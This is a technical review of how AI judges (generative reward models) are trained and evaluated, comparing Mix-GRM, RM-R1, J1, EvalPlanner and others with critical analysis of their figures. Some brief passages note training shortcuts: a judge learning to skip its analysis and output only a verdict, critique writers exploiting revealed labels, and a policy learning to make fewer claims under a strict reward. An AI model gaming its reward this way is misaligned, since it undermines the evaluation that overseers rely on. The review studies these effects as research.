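To make the training examples, DeepSeek-V3 first wrote free-form rationales, then split each one into units, usually three to five. Each unit contains a principle, a judgment of both answers on that principle, and a sub-verdict at the end.

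To make a breadth rationale, the researchers sampled two rationales for the same pair of answers and had the model merge them, combining units with similar principles and dropping the rarest principles. To make a depth rationale, the model first solved the user's task. It then picked the one to three most important principles from the earlier units and judged the answers on them again, using its solution. The solution went into the first unit.

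Both methods take two passes of reasoning, and the resulting judges write similar amounts. The depth judge averages 702 tokens, the mixed judge 731 and the breadth judge 824. Length therefore can't explain much of the results that follow, especially since the breadth judge writes the most and is the least accurate overall.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 9,000 examples, with breadth rationales for preference tasks and depth rationales for correctness tasks. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on another 21,000 examples, using a reward based only on the verdict. The data cover chat, science, code, mathematics, safety and several languages. For comparison, they trained one judge on breadth rationales alone, one on depth rationales alone and a baseline on ordinary unstructured rationales.

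The baseline's examples were slightly worse. Ordinary rationales reached the right verdict 87.1% of the time, merged ones 90.2% and depth ones 88.5%. This probably matters little, because removing every example with a wrong verdict raised accuracy only from 69.8% to 70.1%. (An appendix to the paper says that the unfiltered examples gave better results, which contradicts these figures.)

### Does each style have its own domain?

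The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the same five benchmarks in each domain. It leaves out safety pairs.

| Judge | Preference, after fine-tuning | Correctness, after fine-tuning | Preference, after reinforcement learning | Correctness, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 68.2 | 72.2 | 68.9 | 76.4 |
| Breadth only | 69.3 | 70.2 | 71.0 | 71.5 |
| Depth only | 65.9 | 72.8 | 71.0 | 77.7 |
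| Mixture | 70.0 | 73.5 | 72.6 | 78.7 |

After fine-tuning, the results fit the theory. Judges that reason broadly do better than the baseline on preference tasks and worse on correctness tasks, while judges that reason in depth show the opposite pattern. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a mismatch between reasoning style and task directly lowers accuracy.

Reinforcement learning removes half of this pattern, because the depth judge gains 5.1 points on preference and catches up with the breadth judge, which gains only 1.7. After this training, sending every preference pair to the breadth judge and every correctness pair to the depth judge would give scores of 71.0% on preference and 77.7% on correctness, the same as using the depth judge alone.

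It isn't clear how the depth judge caught up. It may have started to write more principles on chat tasks, since the reward doesn't depend on style. "Depth only" describes the examples it learned from, and the paper doesn't report what its rationales looked like after reinforcement learning.

The mixture still beats the imaginary sorter by 1.6 points on preference and 1.0 on correctness, so its lead must come from something other than choosing between two finished styles. Its training examples may have suited their tasks better. The depth-only judge also had to learn from "solutions" to open-ended chat requests, which may have taught it little.

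#### Exceptions within the domains

Even before reinforcement learning, results on some benchmarks contradicted the theory. Depth scored higher than breadth on the preference part of RM-Bench (70.6% to 65.9%), and breadth scored higher than depth on the correctness part of RMB, which consists of code (86.8% to 81.1%).

The RM-Bench exception may arise because its chat pairs set a right answer against a wrong one. This makes them closer to correctness tasks, on which depth should do well. The pairs also come from only 129 prompts. Without them, breadth would lead on preference after reinforcement learning, by 71.2% to 69.9%, so the tie between the two styles is fragile too.

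Precise instructions cause a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues count them as preference tasks, but a program can check whether an answer keeps to a word limit. The next table shows unweighted averages of the published scores after reinforcement learning, grouped by subject instead of by the two-way split.

| Material | Baseline | Breadth only | Depth only | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (4 sets) | 81.4 | 71.5 | 83.9 | 84.4 |
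| Code (4 sets) | 73.7 | 73.4 | 75.5 | 76.5 |
| Knowledge questions (3 sets) | 60.3 | 56.8 | 61.5 | 61.9 |
| Precise instructions (2 sets) | 43.3 | 42.1 | 41.4 | 47.5 |
| Chat and general helpfulness (4 sets) | 78.0 | 81.1 | 81.4 | 82.1 |
| People's votes (PPE) | 65.8 | 66.0 | 66.0 | 65.9 |

The effect is by far the largest in mathematics, where breadth scores 12 points lower than depth and 10 lower than ordinary rationales. On code, breadth and depth are only two points apart. On PPE's human votes, the purest preference task here, all four judges score within 0.2 points of each other. These results support the narrower claim that a judge shouldn't rely on a list of principles to grade mathematics. They give little reason to think that breadth is especially suited to judging people's preferences, as the paper claims.

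The mixture's lead on preference comes largely from prompts with precise instructions. On the 160 such prompts in RewardBench 2, it scores 37.5% and the depth judge 26.3%, a difference of 18 prompts. (Guessing between two answers would give 50%, so the researchers presumably scored these prompts as a choice among four.) Without both sets of precise-instruction prompts, the preference averages are 78.1% for breadth, 78.3% for depth, 78.8% for the mixture and 75.6% for the baseline, so both structured styles still help.

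Zhang and colleagues give no error bars and report no repeated training runs. For a score near 30% on 160 prompts, the choice of prompts alone gives a standard error of about 3.6 points. Repeating the reinforcement learning could also produce somewhat different judges. The ten-point differences in mathematics, which appear on several benchmarks, are probably real, but a one-point lead may not be.

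### The advertised lead of 8.2 points

In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues say that Mix-GRM surpasses leading open-source reward models by an average of 8.2%. That figure matches the difference between Mix-GRM's average of 79.4% on the five full benchmarks and the mean of 71.2% for the seven models in the comparison. The best of the seven, the scalar model Skywork-Reward-8B, averages 76.5%, which is 2.9 points below Mix-GRM. Skywork scores higher than Mix-GRM on both RewardBenches, and FARE-8B, a judge trained on 2.5 million examples, scores higher on RMB.

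Matching the two styles to tasks adds only 2.5 of the 8.2 points. The baseline judge, with the same starting model and training data, already averages 76.9%, which is 5.7 points above the mean of the seven.

#### How many principles to keep

In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues built breadth rationales from one to four samples, and accuracy rose with each extra sample. When they selected from all the principles in four samples, keeping the ten most frequent worked best, keeping all of them came next, and a random selection was worst. Principles found in only one sample apparently add more noise than information.

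The best version scored 71.8% on preference and 72.7% on correctness. It did better than the main comparison's breadth judge at either stage of training, and nearly matched the fine-tuned depth judge's 72.8% on correctness. So how much breadth lowers correctness depends partly on how researchers build the judge. The main comparison used two samples so that breadth and depth would use equal compute, and a developer who can run four may see a smaller difference between the styles.

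#### Training a policy and picking the best of ten

Zhang and colleagues also used the judge to train a policy, a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without generating new answers during training. GPT-4o-mini wrote five answers to each of 50,000 prompts. The judge compared all ten pairs, and the answers with the most and the fewest wins became the training pair for that prompt.

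The policy's average win rate on two instruction-following tests was 12.1% with Mix-GRM as the judge, 12.0% with FARE-8B, and 5.3% before DPO. On four sets of mathematics problems, the policy averaged 46.4% with Mix-GRM, 45.9% with the next best judge, RubricRM-8B, and 45.0% before DPO. Mix-GRM's leads over the other judges are tiny. The comparison also omits the baseline judge, so it can't show whether the mixed styles helped the policy.

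The results for picking answers are clearer. A Llama-3.1-8B model produced ten answers to each problem in two mathematics and two programming benchmarks, and each judge chose one. Mix-GRM had the highest accuracy on all four. On MATH, it chose a correct answer 43.2% of the time, compared with 37.7% for RM-R1 and 35.2% for FARE-8B. A judge that works out the answer should do well at this, since nine of the ten candidates may be wrong in plausible ways.

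### Does the judge learn to switch by itself?

The mixed judge gets no label for a pair's domain, so it has to choose a style based on the prompt. Its style matched the domain on 73% of test items after fine-tuning and 95% after reinforcement learning. The reward depended only on the verdict, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge learned on its own which style works better in each domain.

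The measure of style relies on features of the text, such as the number of principles and certain trigger phrases. Depth rationales in the training data contain stock phrases that announce a solution to the task. A judge could write such a phrase, produce a poor solution and still choose the longer answer, and the measure would count this as depth.

There is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach this kind of switching. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a small Qwen model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working either forward from the start or backward from the end. Some puzzles give a starting number and a series of operations and ask for the result, and others give the operations and the result and ask for the starting number. The fine-tuning examples used one of the two methods at random, so they didn't show which method suits which puzzle.

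After fine-tuning, the model solved about 80% of the easier puzzles. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning on harder puzzles, rewarding only correct answers. Accuracy rose to at least 95% on both types of puzzle in all three runs, because the model learned to work forward on one type and backward on the other. Models that could use only one method leveled off at about 60% or 50%.

The random assignment makes this experiment convincing, and Mix-GRM lacks it. Its fine-tuning data already paired every preference task with breadth and every correctness task with depth, so reinforcement learning may have produced the rise to 95% by strengthening a pairing the judge had already learned. The incentive to switch styles was also much weaker in Mix-GRM. Working forward solved nearly all the easier puzzles of one type but only 60 to 65% of the other, whereas using the wrong style lowered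 the fine-tuned judges' scores by about three points.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always settle on the better style, either. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on mathematics solutions in several formats. Reinforcement learning then moved nearly all of a model's output to one format, usually the most accurate. But when they doubled the share of one dataset, the model settled on that dataset's format even though another had been more accurate at the start, and the model ended up less accurate.

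A rough calculation suggests that better matching explains only a small part of Mix-GRM's improvement. After fine-tuning, the gap between the single-style judges was 3.4 points on preference and 2.6 on correctness, or 3.0 on average. If using the right style is worth that much to the mixed judge, correcting the style on another 22% of items should add $0.22 \times 3.0 \approx 0.7$ points. The judge gained 3.9 points across the two domains, so most of the improvement must come from better reasoning within each style.

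A cleaner test would be to assign the styles at random during fine-tuning, or reverse them, and check whether reinforcement learning still produced the same match. Zhang and colleagues report no such test.

### RM-R1: sort the prompt first

*RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes the choice of style explicit. In the version built on ordinary chat models, the prompt requires the judge to first label every task as "reasoning" or "chat". Reasoning covers mathematics, code and anything that needs specialist knowledge or several steps of inference, while chat covers open-ended and factual conversation, requests to change a text's style, and safety.

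On a reasoning task, the judge solves the problem and then compares the answers with its own solution. On a chat task, it writes a rubric for that prompt, weights each criterion, justifies the weights and uses the rubric to compare the answers.

Chen and colleagues measured the effect of the sorting step on a 32-billion-parameter judge. They trained both versions in the table by reinforcement learning, without example rationales. The figures are percent accuracy on RewardBench.

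| Prompt | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubrics for every task | 93.0 | 82.5 | 90.8 | 94.2 | 90.1 |
| Sort first, then rubrics or a solution | 92.3 | 82.6 | 91.6 | 96.3 | 90.8 |

Sorting the tasks added 0.7 points, mainly on reasoning, and lost two or three of 358 pairs on ordinary chat. But the new prompt both separated the tasks and told the judge to solve some of them first. The paper doesn't test a prompt that tells the judge to solve every task first, which would show whether the sorting matters. The closest substitute is the depth-only judge in the Mix-GRM study. After reinforcement learning, it matched the breadth judge on preference without sorting.

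Chen and colleagues also built judges from models that had already learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. The published prompt for these judges has no sorting step. At 32 billion parameters, the judge without sorting averaged 81.5% on three benchmarks, against 81.2% for the judge that sorts. It scored higher on RM-Bench (83.9% to 79.1%) but lower on RMB (69.8% to 73.0%). The starting models differ, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sorting, but it shows that a judge can reach about the same average without it.

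#### A question that fits neither label

RM-R1 also has to sort every prompt into one of two groups. In an example from the paper, a user asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. RM-R1 labels this as chat and writes a rubric that gives 40% of the weight to accuracy, 30% to comprehensiveness, 20% to clarity and 10% to helpfulness. It then picks the answer that explains each symptom, partly because the other answer lists "vision loss", which the model judges to be atypical.

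The rubric is sensible, but the objection to vision loss is doubtful, since the disease can damage the retina. A "reasoning" label would have required the judge to work out the symptoms for itself before reading the answers, but the chat route has no such step. Under the rubric's weights, an answer with dangerous errors could also lose all 40% for accuracy and still win on the other three principles.

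### Branch-and-rethink: pick a few principles and look again

A judge can also choose its principles separately for each pair, without sorting tasks into types beforehand. *Think Twice* (Jiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes such a judge from NVIDIA. The paper argues that most judges spread their attention over too many principles and examine none of them closely. In its analysis of an earlier reasoning judge, only about a quarter of what that judge wrote about code dealt with whether the code worked.

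Their judge reads each pair of answers twice:

1. It picks one to three principles from a fixed list that includes factual accuracy, logical reasoning, safety and clarity. For each answer, it notes possible problems under those principles.
2. It reads the answers again with these notes and applies an order of priority. On factual and technical tasks, correctness comes before process and process before presentation. On creative tasks, the user's intent comes first, then the quality of the content, then creativity. On tasks with strict instructions, following them comes first. The judge then gives its verdict.

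Ranking principles by priority avoids the double counting that can occur with an unranked list. In the boiling-water example, answer A wins on correctness, regardless of how answer B is formatted.

On RM-Bench, the judge picked 2.5 principles on average. It included safety as a principle for 91% of the safety pairs and working code for 94% of the code pairs, so it effectively sorts the tasks without instructions to do so. Training rewarded the judge based only on its verdict, with a heavy penalty for leaving out part of the required format. Without the penalty, the judge learned to skip the analysis and write little more than a verdict.

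The table compares it with RM-R1, in percent. The last column gives seconds per pair on two H100 chips.

| Judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1, 7B | 85.2 | 70.2 | 66.4 | 73.9 | 5.1 |
| RM-R1, 32B | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 | 81.2 | 10.3 |
| Branch-and-rethink, 8B | 91.0 | 85.0 | 71.8 | 82.6 | 9.5 |
| Branch-and-rethink, 14B | 92.1 | 85.9 | 74.7 | 84.2 | 15.9 |

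The comparison somewhat favors the NVIDIA judges, because they started from Qwen3 and these RM-R1 models from the older Qwen2.5. Jiao and colleagues' tests on variants of their own judge are more informative. When the 14B judge gave its verdict right after the first reading, its average fell from 84.2% to 81.7%. When it read twice but didn't pick any principles, the average was 82.5%. Putting both readings into a single prompt also hurt performance, as did adding a third or fourth reading, after which the judge may have started to find errors that weren't there.

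These tests support adding a second, focused reading. They don't separate the effect of choosing principles from the effect of the order of priority, because the variant that picked no principles also got a generic instruction for its second reading. The order of priority could account for much of the benefit.

In the Mix-GRM study, Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy rose when breadth rationales drew their principles from more samples. That result does not necessarily conflict with picking two or three principles, because Zhang and colleagues varied the principles in training examples for a judge with no order of priority. Jiao and colleagues never tested their judge with a longer list. Neither study establishes the best number of principles for judges in general.

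*C2* (April 2026) makes an even simpler choice, which is whether to use a rubric at all. A separate model writes a rubric, and the judge labels it "helpful" or "misleading" before judging the answers. If the label is "misleading", the system discards that verdict and runs the judge again without the rubric. This could protect a judge on ordinary chat, where generated rubrics lowered one judge's accuracy by ten points in the OpenRubrics tests. It depends on the judge recognizing a bad rubric, which it may not do if it tends to miss the same problems as the model that wrote the rubric.

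### Learning from specialists

The methods above specify what kind of rationale the judge should write. In *RM-OPD*, Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) instead trained three specialist judges, one each for mathematics, code and safety, then taught a single judge to imitate all three.

They did this because training on mixed tasks made the skills interfere with one another. Training a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics alone raised its accuracy on the mathematics part of RewardBench from 86.6% to 96.4%, but lowered its accuracy on safety from 71.9% to 68.9%. Adding code and safety to the training data lowered accuracy on mathematics to 92.6% and raised accuracy on safety to 82.2%.

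In the new method, the general judge writes a rationale, and the specialist for the task's domain rates each token by how likely the specialist would have been to write it. The general judge then learns to write more like the specialist. The judge needs domain labels only during training.

The general judge averaged 79.5% on twelve test sets, while using the right specialist for each set would have given 79.1%. As with Mix-GRM, perfectly matching each test set to a specialist would gain nothing over using one well-trained judge. The general judge was slightly worse than the specialists on mathematics and code but 2.2 points better on safety.

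None of the three specialists covers ordinary preferences, so we can't tell from the study whether breadth and depth conflict. The judge's results outside the training domains are mixed. It scored 5.3 points higher than a judge trained on the same mixture with verdict-only rewards when picking the best of several pieces of creative writing, but lower when comparing pieces in pairs (65.0% against 67.7%).

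### Tasks that need both styles

Many real requests span more than one domain. For example, a homeowner might ask for a report on whether to replace a gas boiler with a heat pump. A good report needs correct prices and correctly calculated running costs, but it also has to cover the right questions and be readable. Getting the running costs wrong or leaving out the installation costs could lead the homeowner to a bad decision, even if the rest of the report is good.

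Sorting requests into reasoning and chat works badly for a research report that includes a calculation. If RM-R1 labels the request as reasoning, it has to solve the task itself, which would mean researching and writing its own report. If it labels the request as chat, it judges by a rubric and may never check the calculation. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in Mix-GRM, giving research reports as an example. They warn that a judge that has learned to separate the two styles of reasoning sharply may be worse at combining them. They suggest new benchmarks for mixed tasks, but none of the five benchmarks they used tests this directly.

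A more promising approach is to choose the style for each principle rather than for the whole task. The judge would recalculate the running costs, look up the prices and assess the writing by reading it. Mix-GRM's format already allows this, because a depth rationale keeps its solution in one unit, and units on coverage and clarity could follow.

*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) describes a system like this. As in OpenRubrics, a model reads only the user's request and writes hard rules and principles. An answer that breaks a hard rule is unacceptable, but answers can satisfy a principle to varying degrees. Some hard rules need a tool to check and others only a careful reading, so the kind of criterion doesn't determine how the judge checks it.

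One simple way to combine the two is to extend the weighted sum of sub-verdicts:

$$s(y) = g(y) \sum_k w_k\, q_k(y).$$

Here $g(y)$ is 1 if answer $y$ satisfies every hard rule and 0 otherwise, and $q_k(y)$ is a score between 0 and 1 for principle $k$. A report that breaks a hard rule gets zero, even if it is well written.

Such a rule is too strict to apply to every fact in a long report. Suppose a report makes 40 true factual claims, and the judge wrongly rejects a true claim 1% of the time. If these mistakes are independent, the report passes with probability $0.99^{40} \approx 67\%$, so about a third of such reports would score zero. Longer reports would fail more often because they contain more claims, and a policy trained on this reward could learn to make fewer claims. It makes more sense to reserve hard rules for the user's explicit demands and the few facts that decide the conclusion,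 and to deduct points for each smaller error.

*Open Rubric System* (2026) combines the styles in the reward rather than in one rationale. For qualities such as helpfulness and creativity, a judge compares two answers using a rubric adapted to that pair. For mathematics, strict formatting and other parts with a checkable result, the system scores each answer separately. It then adds both kinds of evidence into one reward. The developers have to decide how much weight to give a correct calculation relative to a better-written explanation, and a report like the homeowner's has no label for the right weighting.

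## Training a judge to reason

Mix-GRM and RM-R1 reason in different styles, but their builders followed much the same procedure:

1. Collect pairs of answers with a label for the better one.
2. Obtain written rationales for some of the pairs.
3. Discard the rationales that end in the wrong verdict.
4. Fine-tune the model on the rest.
5. Apply reinforcement learning with a reward that depends only on the verdict.

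Some projects skip the rationales and go straight to reinforcement learning, while others stop after fine-tuning.

### Collecting labeled pairs

Labels for correctness tasks are easy to produce. A builder samples many answers to a problem with a known solution and pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, collected up to 20 responses per question this way for a family of judges called FARE. They used 12 models so that the judges wouldn't learn just one model's style. For tool use, a program inserted an error, such as an extra argument, into a correct function call.

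Chat requests have no known correct answer, and having people compare answers is slow. Self-Taught Evaluators, a method from 2024, deliberately produces a worse answer by having a language model slightly change the user's request and answer the changed version. That answer then becomes the rejected one for the original request.

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this trick to build 17,000 chat pairs and adds 5,000 pairs from MATH. In one pair, the user describes an impossible arrangement of three objects in a line and asks whether it is possible. The changed request reverses two of the relations, which makes the arrangement possible. The rejected answer says that it is possible, which is right for the changed request but wrong for the original.

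Such pairs teach a judge to notice when an answer misses the request, but they contain no information about which of two good answers people prefer. J1's results reflect this. At 70 billion parameters, training raised accuracy on the correctness half of PPE from 65.7% to 72.9%, while the published averages over both halves imply that accuracy on the half with human votes stayed at about 66%.

### Where the rationales come from

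A stronger model usually writes better rationales than the judge could. GenPRM and Think-RM, for example, were trained on rationales written by QwQ-32B. Xu and colleagues object that this trains the judge on text it would not have written. When the judge makes its own mistake partway through a rationale, it is in a situation that the stronger model's examples never covered. The choice of stronger model also has a large effect on the result.

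This mismatch disappears if the judge writes its own rationales. But the judge can then learn only from reasoning it already produces some of the time, so it learns nothing from pairs on which it always fails.

Showing the label to the model that writes the rationales avoids that problem. If a judge picks the right answer to a hard pair only 10% of the time, four samples will all be wrong with probability $0.9^4 \approx 66\%$, whereas a model given the label can write a rationale with the right verdict every time.

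A model that is told the winner before it writes a rationale can start from that verdict and look for something to praise. Given two travel posts about Hawaii, it can praise the first for its vivid detail or the second for its tighter structure, depending on which one the prompt names as the winner. Either rationale reads well but may have nothing to do with why readers chose that post. A judge trained on such text learns to write praise, but in use it has no label showing which post to praise.

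Filtering a model's own rationales works differently. If $v^*$ is the right verdict, the rationales that survive the filter follow the distribution

$$P(c \mid x, v^*) = \frac{P(c \mid x)\, P(v^* \mid c, x)}{P(v^* \mid x)}.$$

These are rationales $c$ that the model writes without help, weighted by how often they lead to the right verdict. A prompt that reveals the label can instead produce rationales with a tiny $P(c \mid x)$, which the model would almost never write without seeing the label.

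DeepSeek-GRM revealed the answer to the critique writer only for pairs that were otherwise too hard, and still found shortcuts in the critiques. Showing the writer a reference solution, as Generative Verifiers did, is safer than showing it a label, because the writer can use a solution to locate an error, while a label only identifies the winner. This option isn't available for matters of taste, which have no reference solution.

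### A right verdict is a weak filter

If a judge guesses which of two answers is better, at least one of four guesses will be right with probability $1 - 0.5^4 \approx 94\%$. A builder who samples four rationales per pair and keeps one that reaches the correct verdict will therefore keep a rationale for nearly every pair the judge didn't understand. Requiring at least three correct verdicts out of four lowers the probability to 31%.

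When Liang and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on its own rationales, selected by verdict, its accuracy on RewardBench fell. They attribute the drop to errors early in a rationale that carry over into the rest of it. Their full method used a stricter filter, which kept a judgment only if it agreed with both the label and the majority of the samples for the same criterion. Fine-tuning on these judgments gained 2.8 points over the starting model. This gain can't be credited to the filter alone, because the rationales also came from a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B.

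A stricter filter also removes more of the hard pairs. *Judging the Justification* (2026) drops a pair only if all of the judge's readable verdicts on it are wrong, but even this mild rule removes the pairs on which the judge most needs to improve.

### Self-Taught Evaluators and EvalPlanner

Self-Taught Evaluators repeats the first four steps in a loop. The model judges its synthetic pairs, the builder keeps the rationales that reach the right verdict, and fine-tuning on them produces a better judge. This judge writes the rationales for the next round, but each round of fine-tuning starts from the original model. Whitehouse and colleagues report that the 70-billion-parameter version scored 90.0% on RewardBench, compared with 84.1% for Llama-3.1-405B with only a prompt.

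Several of the same researchers later built EvalPlanner (2025), which first writes a plan for judging the answers and then carries it out. After fine-tuning, EvalPlanner trains with DPO, the method that Mix-GRM's builders used for their policy. For a judge, each training pair consists of two rationales about the same answers, one reaching the right verdict and the other the wrong one. This lets the judge learn from its mistakes, which fine-tuning alone discards.

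DPO also takes little compute, because the judge doesn't have to write new rationales while it trains. *Judging the Justification* did all its training on four GPUs by updating only a small set of added parameters. J1 needed eight GPUs for its 8-billion-parameter judge and 64 for the largest. *Think-J* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an offline and an online way to train a judge that starts from a small set of curated examples. The offline version trains a separate critic model to pick the good and bad rationales, and the online version scores new rationales by rule.

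J1 can be compared fairly directly with EvalPlanner because both were trained on pairs made in the same way. J1 was trained by reinforcement learning alone, without a fine-tuning stage. The table gives accuracy in percent. On JudgeBench, a pair counts as correct only if the judge is right in both orders, so guessing scores 25%.

| Starting model | Judge | PPE correctness | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
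|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | Prompt only | 54.7 | 54.0 | 32.3 |
| | EvalPlanner | 52.8 | 68.1 | 30.2 |
| | J1 | 59.2 | 73.4 | 42.0 |
| Llama, 70B | Prompt only | 65.7 | 69.5 | 48.6 |
| | EvalPlanner | 70.2 | 82.1 | 56.6 |
| | J1 | 72.9 | 82.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Prompt only | 66.5 | 88.1 | 70.8 |
| | J1 | 76.8 | 90.3 | 71.4 |

The small EvalPlanner became much better at ignoring style, which RM-Bench measures, but slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. J1 improved on everything. At 70 billion parameters, the gap between them is much smaller, and EvalPlanner is ahead on RewardBench (93.8% to 93.3%).

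Planning seems to matter little. When Whitehouse and colleagues trained J1 with a prompt to make a plan and carry it out, the 8-billion-parameter judge averaged 62.1% on five benchmarks, compared with 61.8% with their ordinary prompt. J1's advantage over EvalPlanner therefore probably comes from its training method, in which the judge keeps learning from rationales it has just written.

### Reinforcement learning on one pair

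In one of J1's published examples, the task is to add up the sums of all two-element subsets of {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6}. Each number appears in five subsets, so the total is 5 × 21 = 105. Answer A gives 105, and Answer B contains a mistake in the final addition.

Suppose a judge in training writes eight rationales for this pair, and six of them choose A. Right verdicts earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, so the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25} \approx 0.43$. GRPO converts each reward $r_i$ into an advantage:

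$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_8)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_8)}.$$

| Verdict | Rationales | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | 6 | 1 | +0.58 |
| B (wrong) | 2 | 0 | −1.73 |

Training then makes the six rationales that ended with a verdict for A more probable and the two that ended with a verdict for B less probable. Each wrong rationale gets three times as much weight as each right one, because there are a third as many wrong ones.

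The advantages depend on the group, not on the size of the rewards. If wrong verdicts earned −1 instead of 0, the average reward would be 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.87, and the advantages would again be +0.58 and −1.73. Whitehouse and colleagues tried a negative reward for wrong verdicts and report that the judge's average score fell from 61.8% to 60.4%. By the standard formula, this change should have no effect unless some outputs, such as unreadable ones, got a third reward value. The 1.4-point drop may be chance variation between training runs, in which case several of J1's smaller comparisons mean little.

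#### When all the verdicts agree

If all eight rationales choose A, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from the pair. The same happens if all eight choose B, so the judge gets no correction on pairs it reliably gets wrong. Agreement is common once a judge is fairly good. A judge that is right 95% of the time on a pair gets all eight right with probability $0.95^8 \approx 66\%$.

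*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes training a judge for Indian languages and reports that all samples chose the same side in 78% of groups. The 26-billion-parameter judge, built on Google's Gemma 4, scores each answer's helpfulness and rates how much better one answer is than the other. A correct ranking earns 4 points, and the judge loses points for the distance between its ratings and the labeled ones. For the relative rating, the penalty is 1.2 times the Huber loss, which is half the squared error when the error is small. If two rationales choose the right answer and the only error is one point on one rationale's relative rating, their rewards are 4.0 and 3.4, so the judge can still learn from a group whose samples all chose the same side.

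The developers found that the judge's calibration kept improving during training while its accuracy did not. That makes sense if the judgments within most groups differ only in their ratings. Better calibration helps when the judge's scores serve as graded rewards, but it won't fix pairs on which the judge always picks the wrong side.

#### Good and bad reasons earn the same credit

In one of the six correct rationales, the judge might calculate 105 and find the error in Answer B's addition. In another, it might prefer Answer A for listing the subsets neatly. Both rationales have an advantage of +0.58, which applies to every token they contain. If the judge calculates 105 correctly in a third rationale but then names B by mistake at the end, that rationale gets −1.73, and its correct calculation becomes less probable.

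*REAL* (2026) explains that training commonly treats the whole output as a single action and weights the update by the reward. Pan and colleagues say this makes credit hard to assign, because the reward is zero for every token except the last.

Some of this averages out over thousands of pairs, since a judge that prefers neat answers loses reward whenever the neat answer is wrong. But if the neat answer is right in 70% of the training pairs, the preference disappears only if the judge also writes rationales that are right more than 70% of the time. It may never write such rationales for pairs where it can't follow the mathematics.

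### J1's rewards for a consistent verdict

J1 trains the judge on every pair of answers in both orders, and one version rewards the judge only if it picks the right answer both times. The table shows how this affected the 8-billion-parameter judge's results on PPE correctness, in percent. "Accuracy" is the average over the two orders.

| Training | Accuracy | Right in both orders | Verdict changes with order |
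|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.4 | 30.2 | 44.1 |
| Each pair in one random order | 58.0 | 38.3 | 36.7 |
| Each pair in both orders | 58.8 | 39.1 | 36.8 |
| Both orders, with the consistency reward | 58.3 | 43.9 | 28.7 |

The consistency reward reduced position bias without making the judge more accurate. The share of pairs the judge got right in both orders was 4.8 points higher than with ordinary training on both orders, but the share it got wrong in both orders also rose by 3.3 points, from 24.1% to 27.4%.

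A judge that scores one answer at a time can't have position bias, but labels for single answers are hard to get, so Whitehouse and colleagues trained one on pairs. The judge scores the two answers separately, from 0 to 10, and earns the reward if the better answer gets the higher score. At 70 billion parameters, this judge ranked 65.0% of PPE's correctness pairs correctly, while the pairwise judge picked the better answer in both orders on 61.2%. The single-answer judge gave tied scores on 13.7% of pairs. The strongest J1, built on Qwen3-32B, was trained both to score single answers and to compare pairs, and it gained about two points over a version trained only to compare pairs.

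J1 also tests whether the reasoning is worth training. A scalar model trained on the same data, from the same 8-billion-parameter starting model, averaged 66.6% on the five benchmarks, and J1 averaged 69.2%. (These averages are higher than the ones above because they don't require the judge to be right in both orders.) The largest difference was 7.4 points, probably on JudgeBench. The paper's table lists it under RM-Bench, but the columns for the two benchmarks appear to be swapped, since J1's RM-Bench score elsewhere matches the column labeled JudgeBench. The scalar model was probably 0.6 points ahead on RM-Bench.

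#### What happened to the rationales

The rationales of most pairwise J1 judges settled at about 500 tokens during training. Those of the single-answer judge settled at 300 to 400, since it has no second answer to compare. Reinforcement learning shortened Think-RM's rationales by almost half, because that judge had first been trained to imitate very long ones. When Whitehouse and colleagues added a bonus for more varied output, J1's rationales became longer but more repetitive, and its average score fell by about two and a half points.

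According to Whitehouse and colleagues, J1 learned to set out criteria, write its own reference answer, recheck its first impression and explain what was wrong with the weaker answer. But the training prompt asks for criteria, a detailed comparison and, where helpful, a reference answer, so the judge didn't have to discover these. The rechecking may come from Qwen3, which already reasons that way. The researchers give only examples of these habits. To show that training changed the form of the rationales, they would have to count the habits before and after training.

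### JudgeLRM and the Reward Reasoning Model

Two other judges from 2025 also rely mostly on reinforcement learning. JudgeLRM-7B was trained on 100,000 examples without a fine-tuning stage, while RM-R1 used 9,000 examples for fine-tuning and 64,000 for reinforcement learning. In the Mix-GRM comparison by Zhang and colleagues, JudgeLRM-7B averaged 68.8% on five benchmarks, and the two 7-billion-parameter versions of RM-R1 averaged 67.2% and 70.1%. These scores don't favor training with or without a fine-tuning stage, and the judges also differ in their data and starting models.

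JudgeLRM scored 78.5% on RM-Bench, the highest of the open judges that Zhang and colleagues compared with their own, but only 55.6% on RewardBench 2. The Reward Reasoning Model's scores varied within RewardBench, from 98.3% on Reasoning to 81.1% on Chat Hard. The best J1 had about the same score on Reasoning but reached 89.5% on Chat Hard.

Skipping the rationales saves work and keeps the judge from learning a teacher's mistakes, but the judge can then improve only on reasoning that it sometimes produces by itself. Good examples at the start seem to have a lasting effect. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, Mix-GRM scored 1.8 points higher than the baseline judge after fine-tuning, and 2.5 points higher after both had gone through the same reinforcement learning.

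### FARE: many examples and no reinforcement learning

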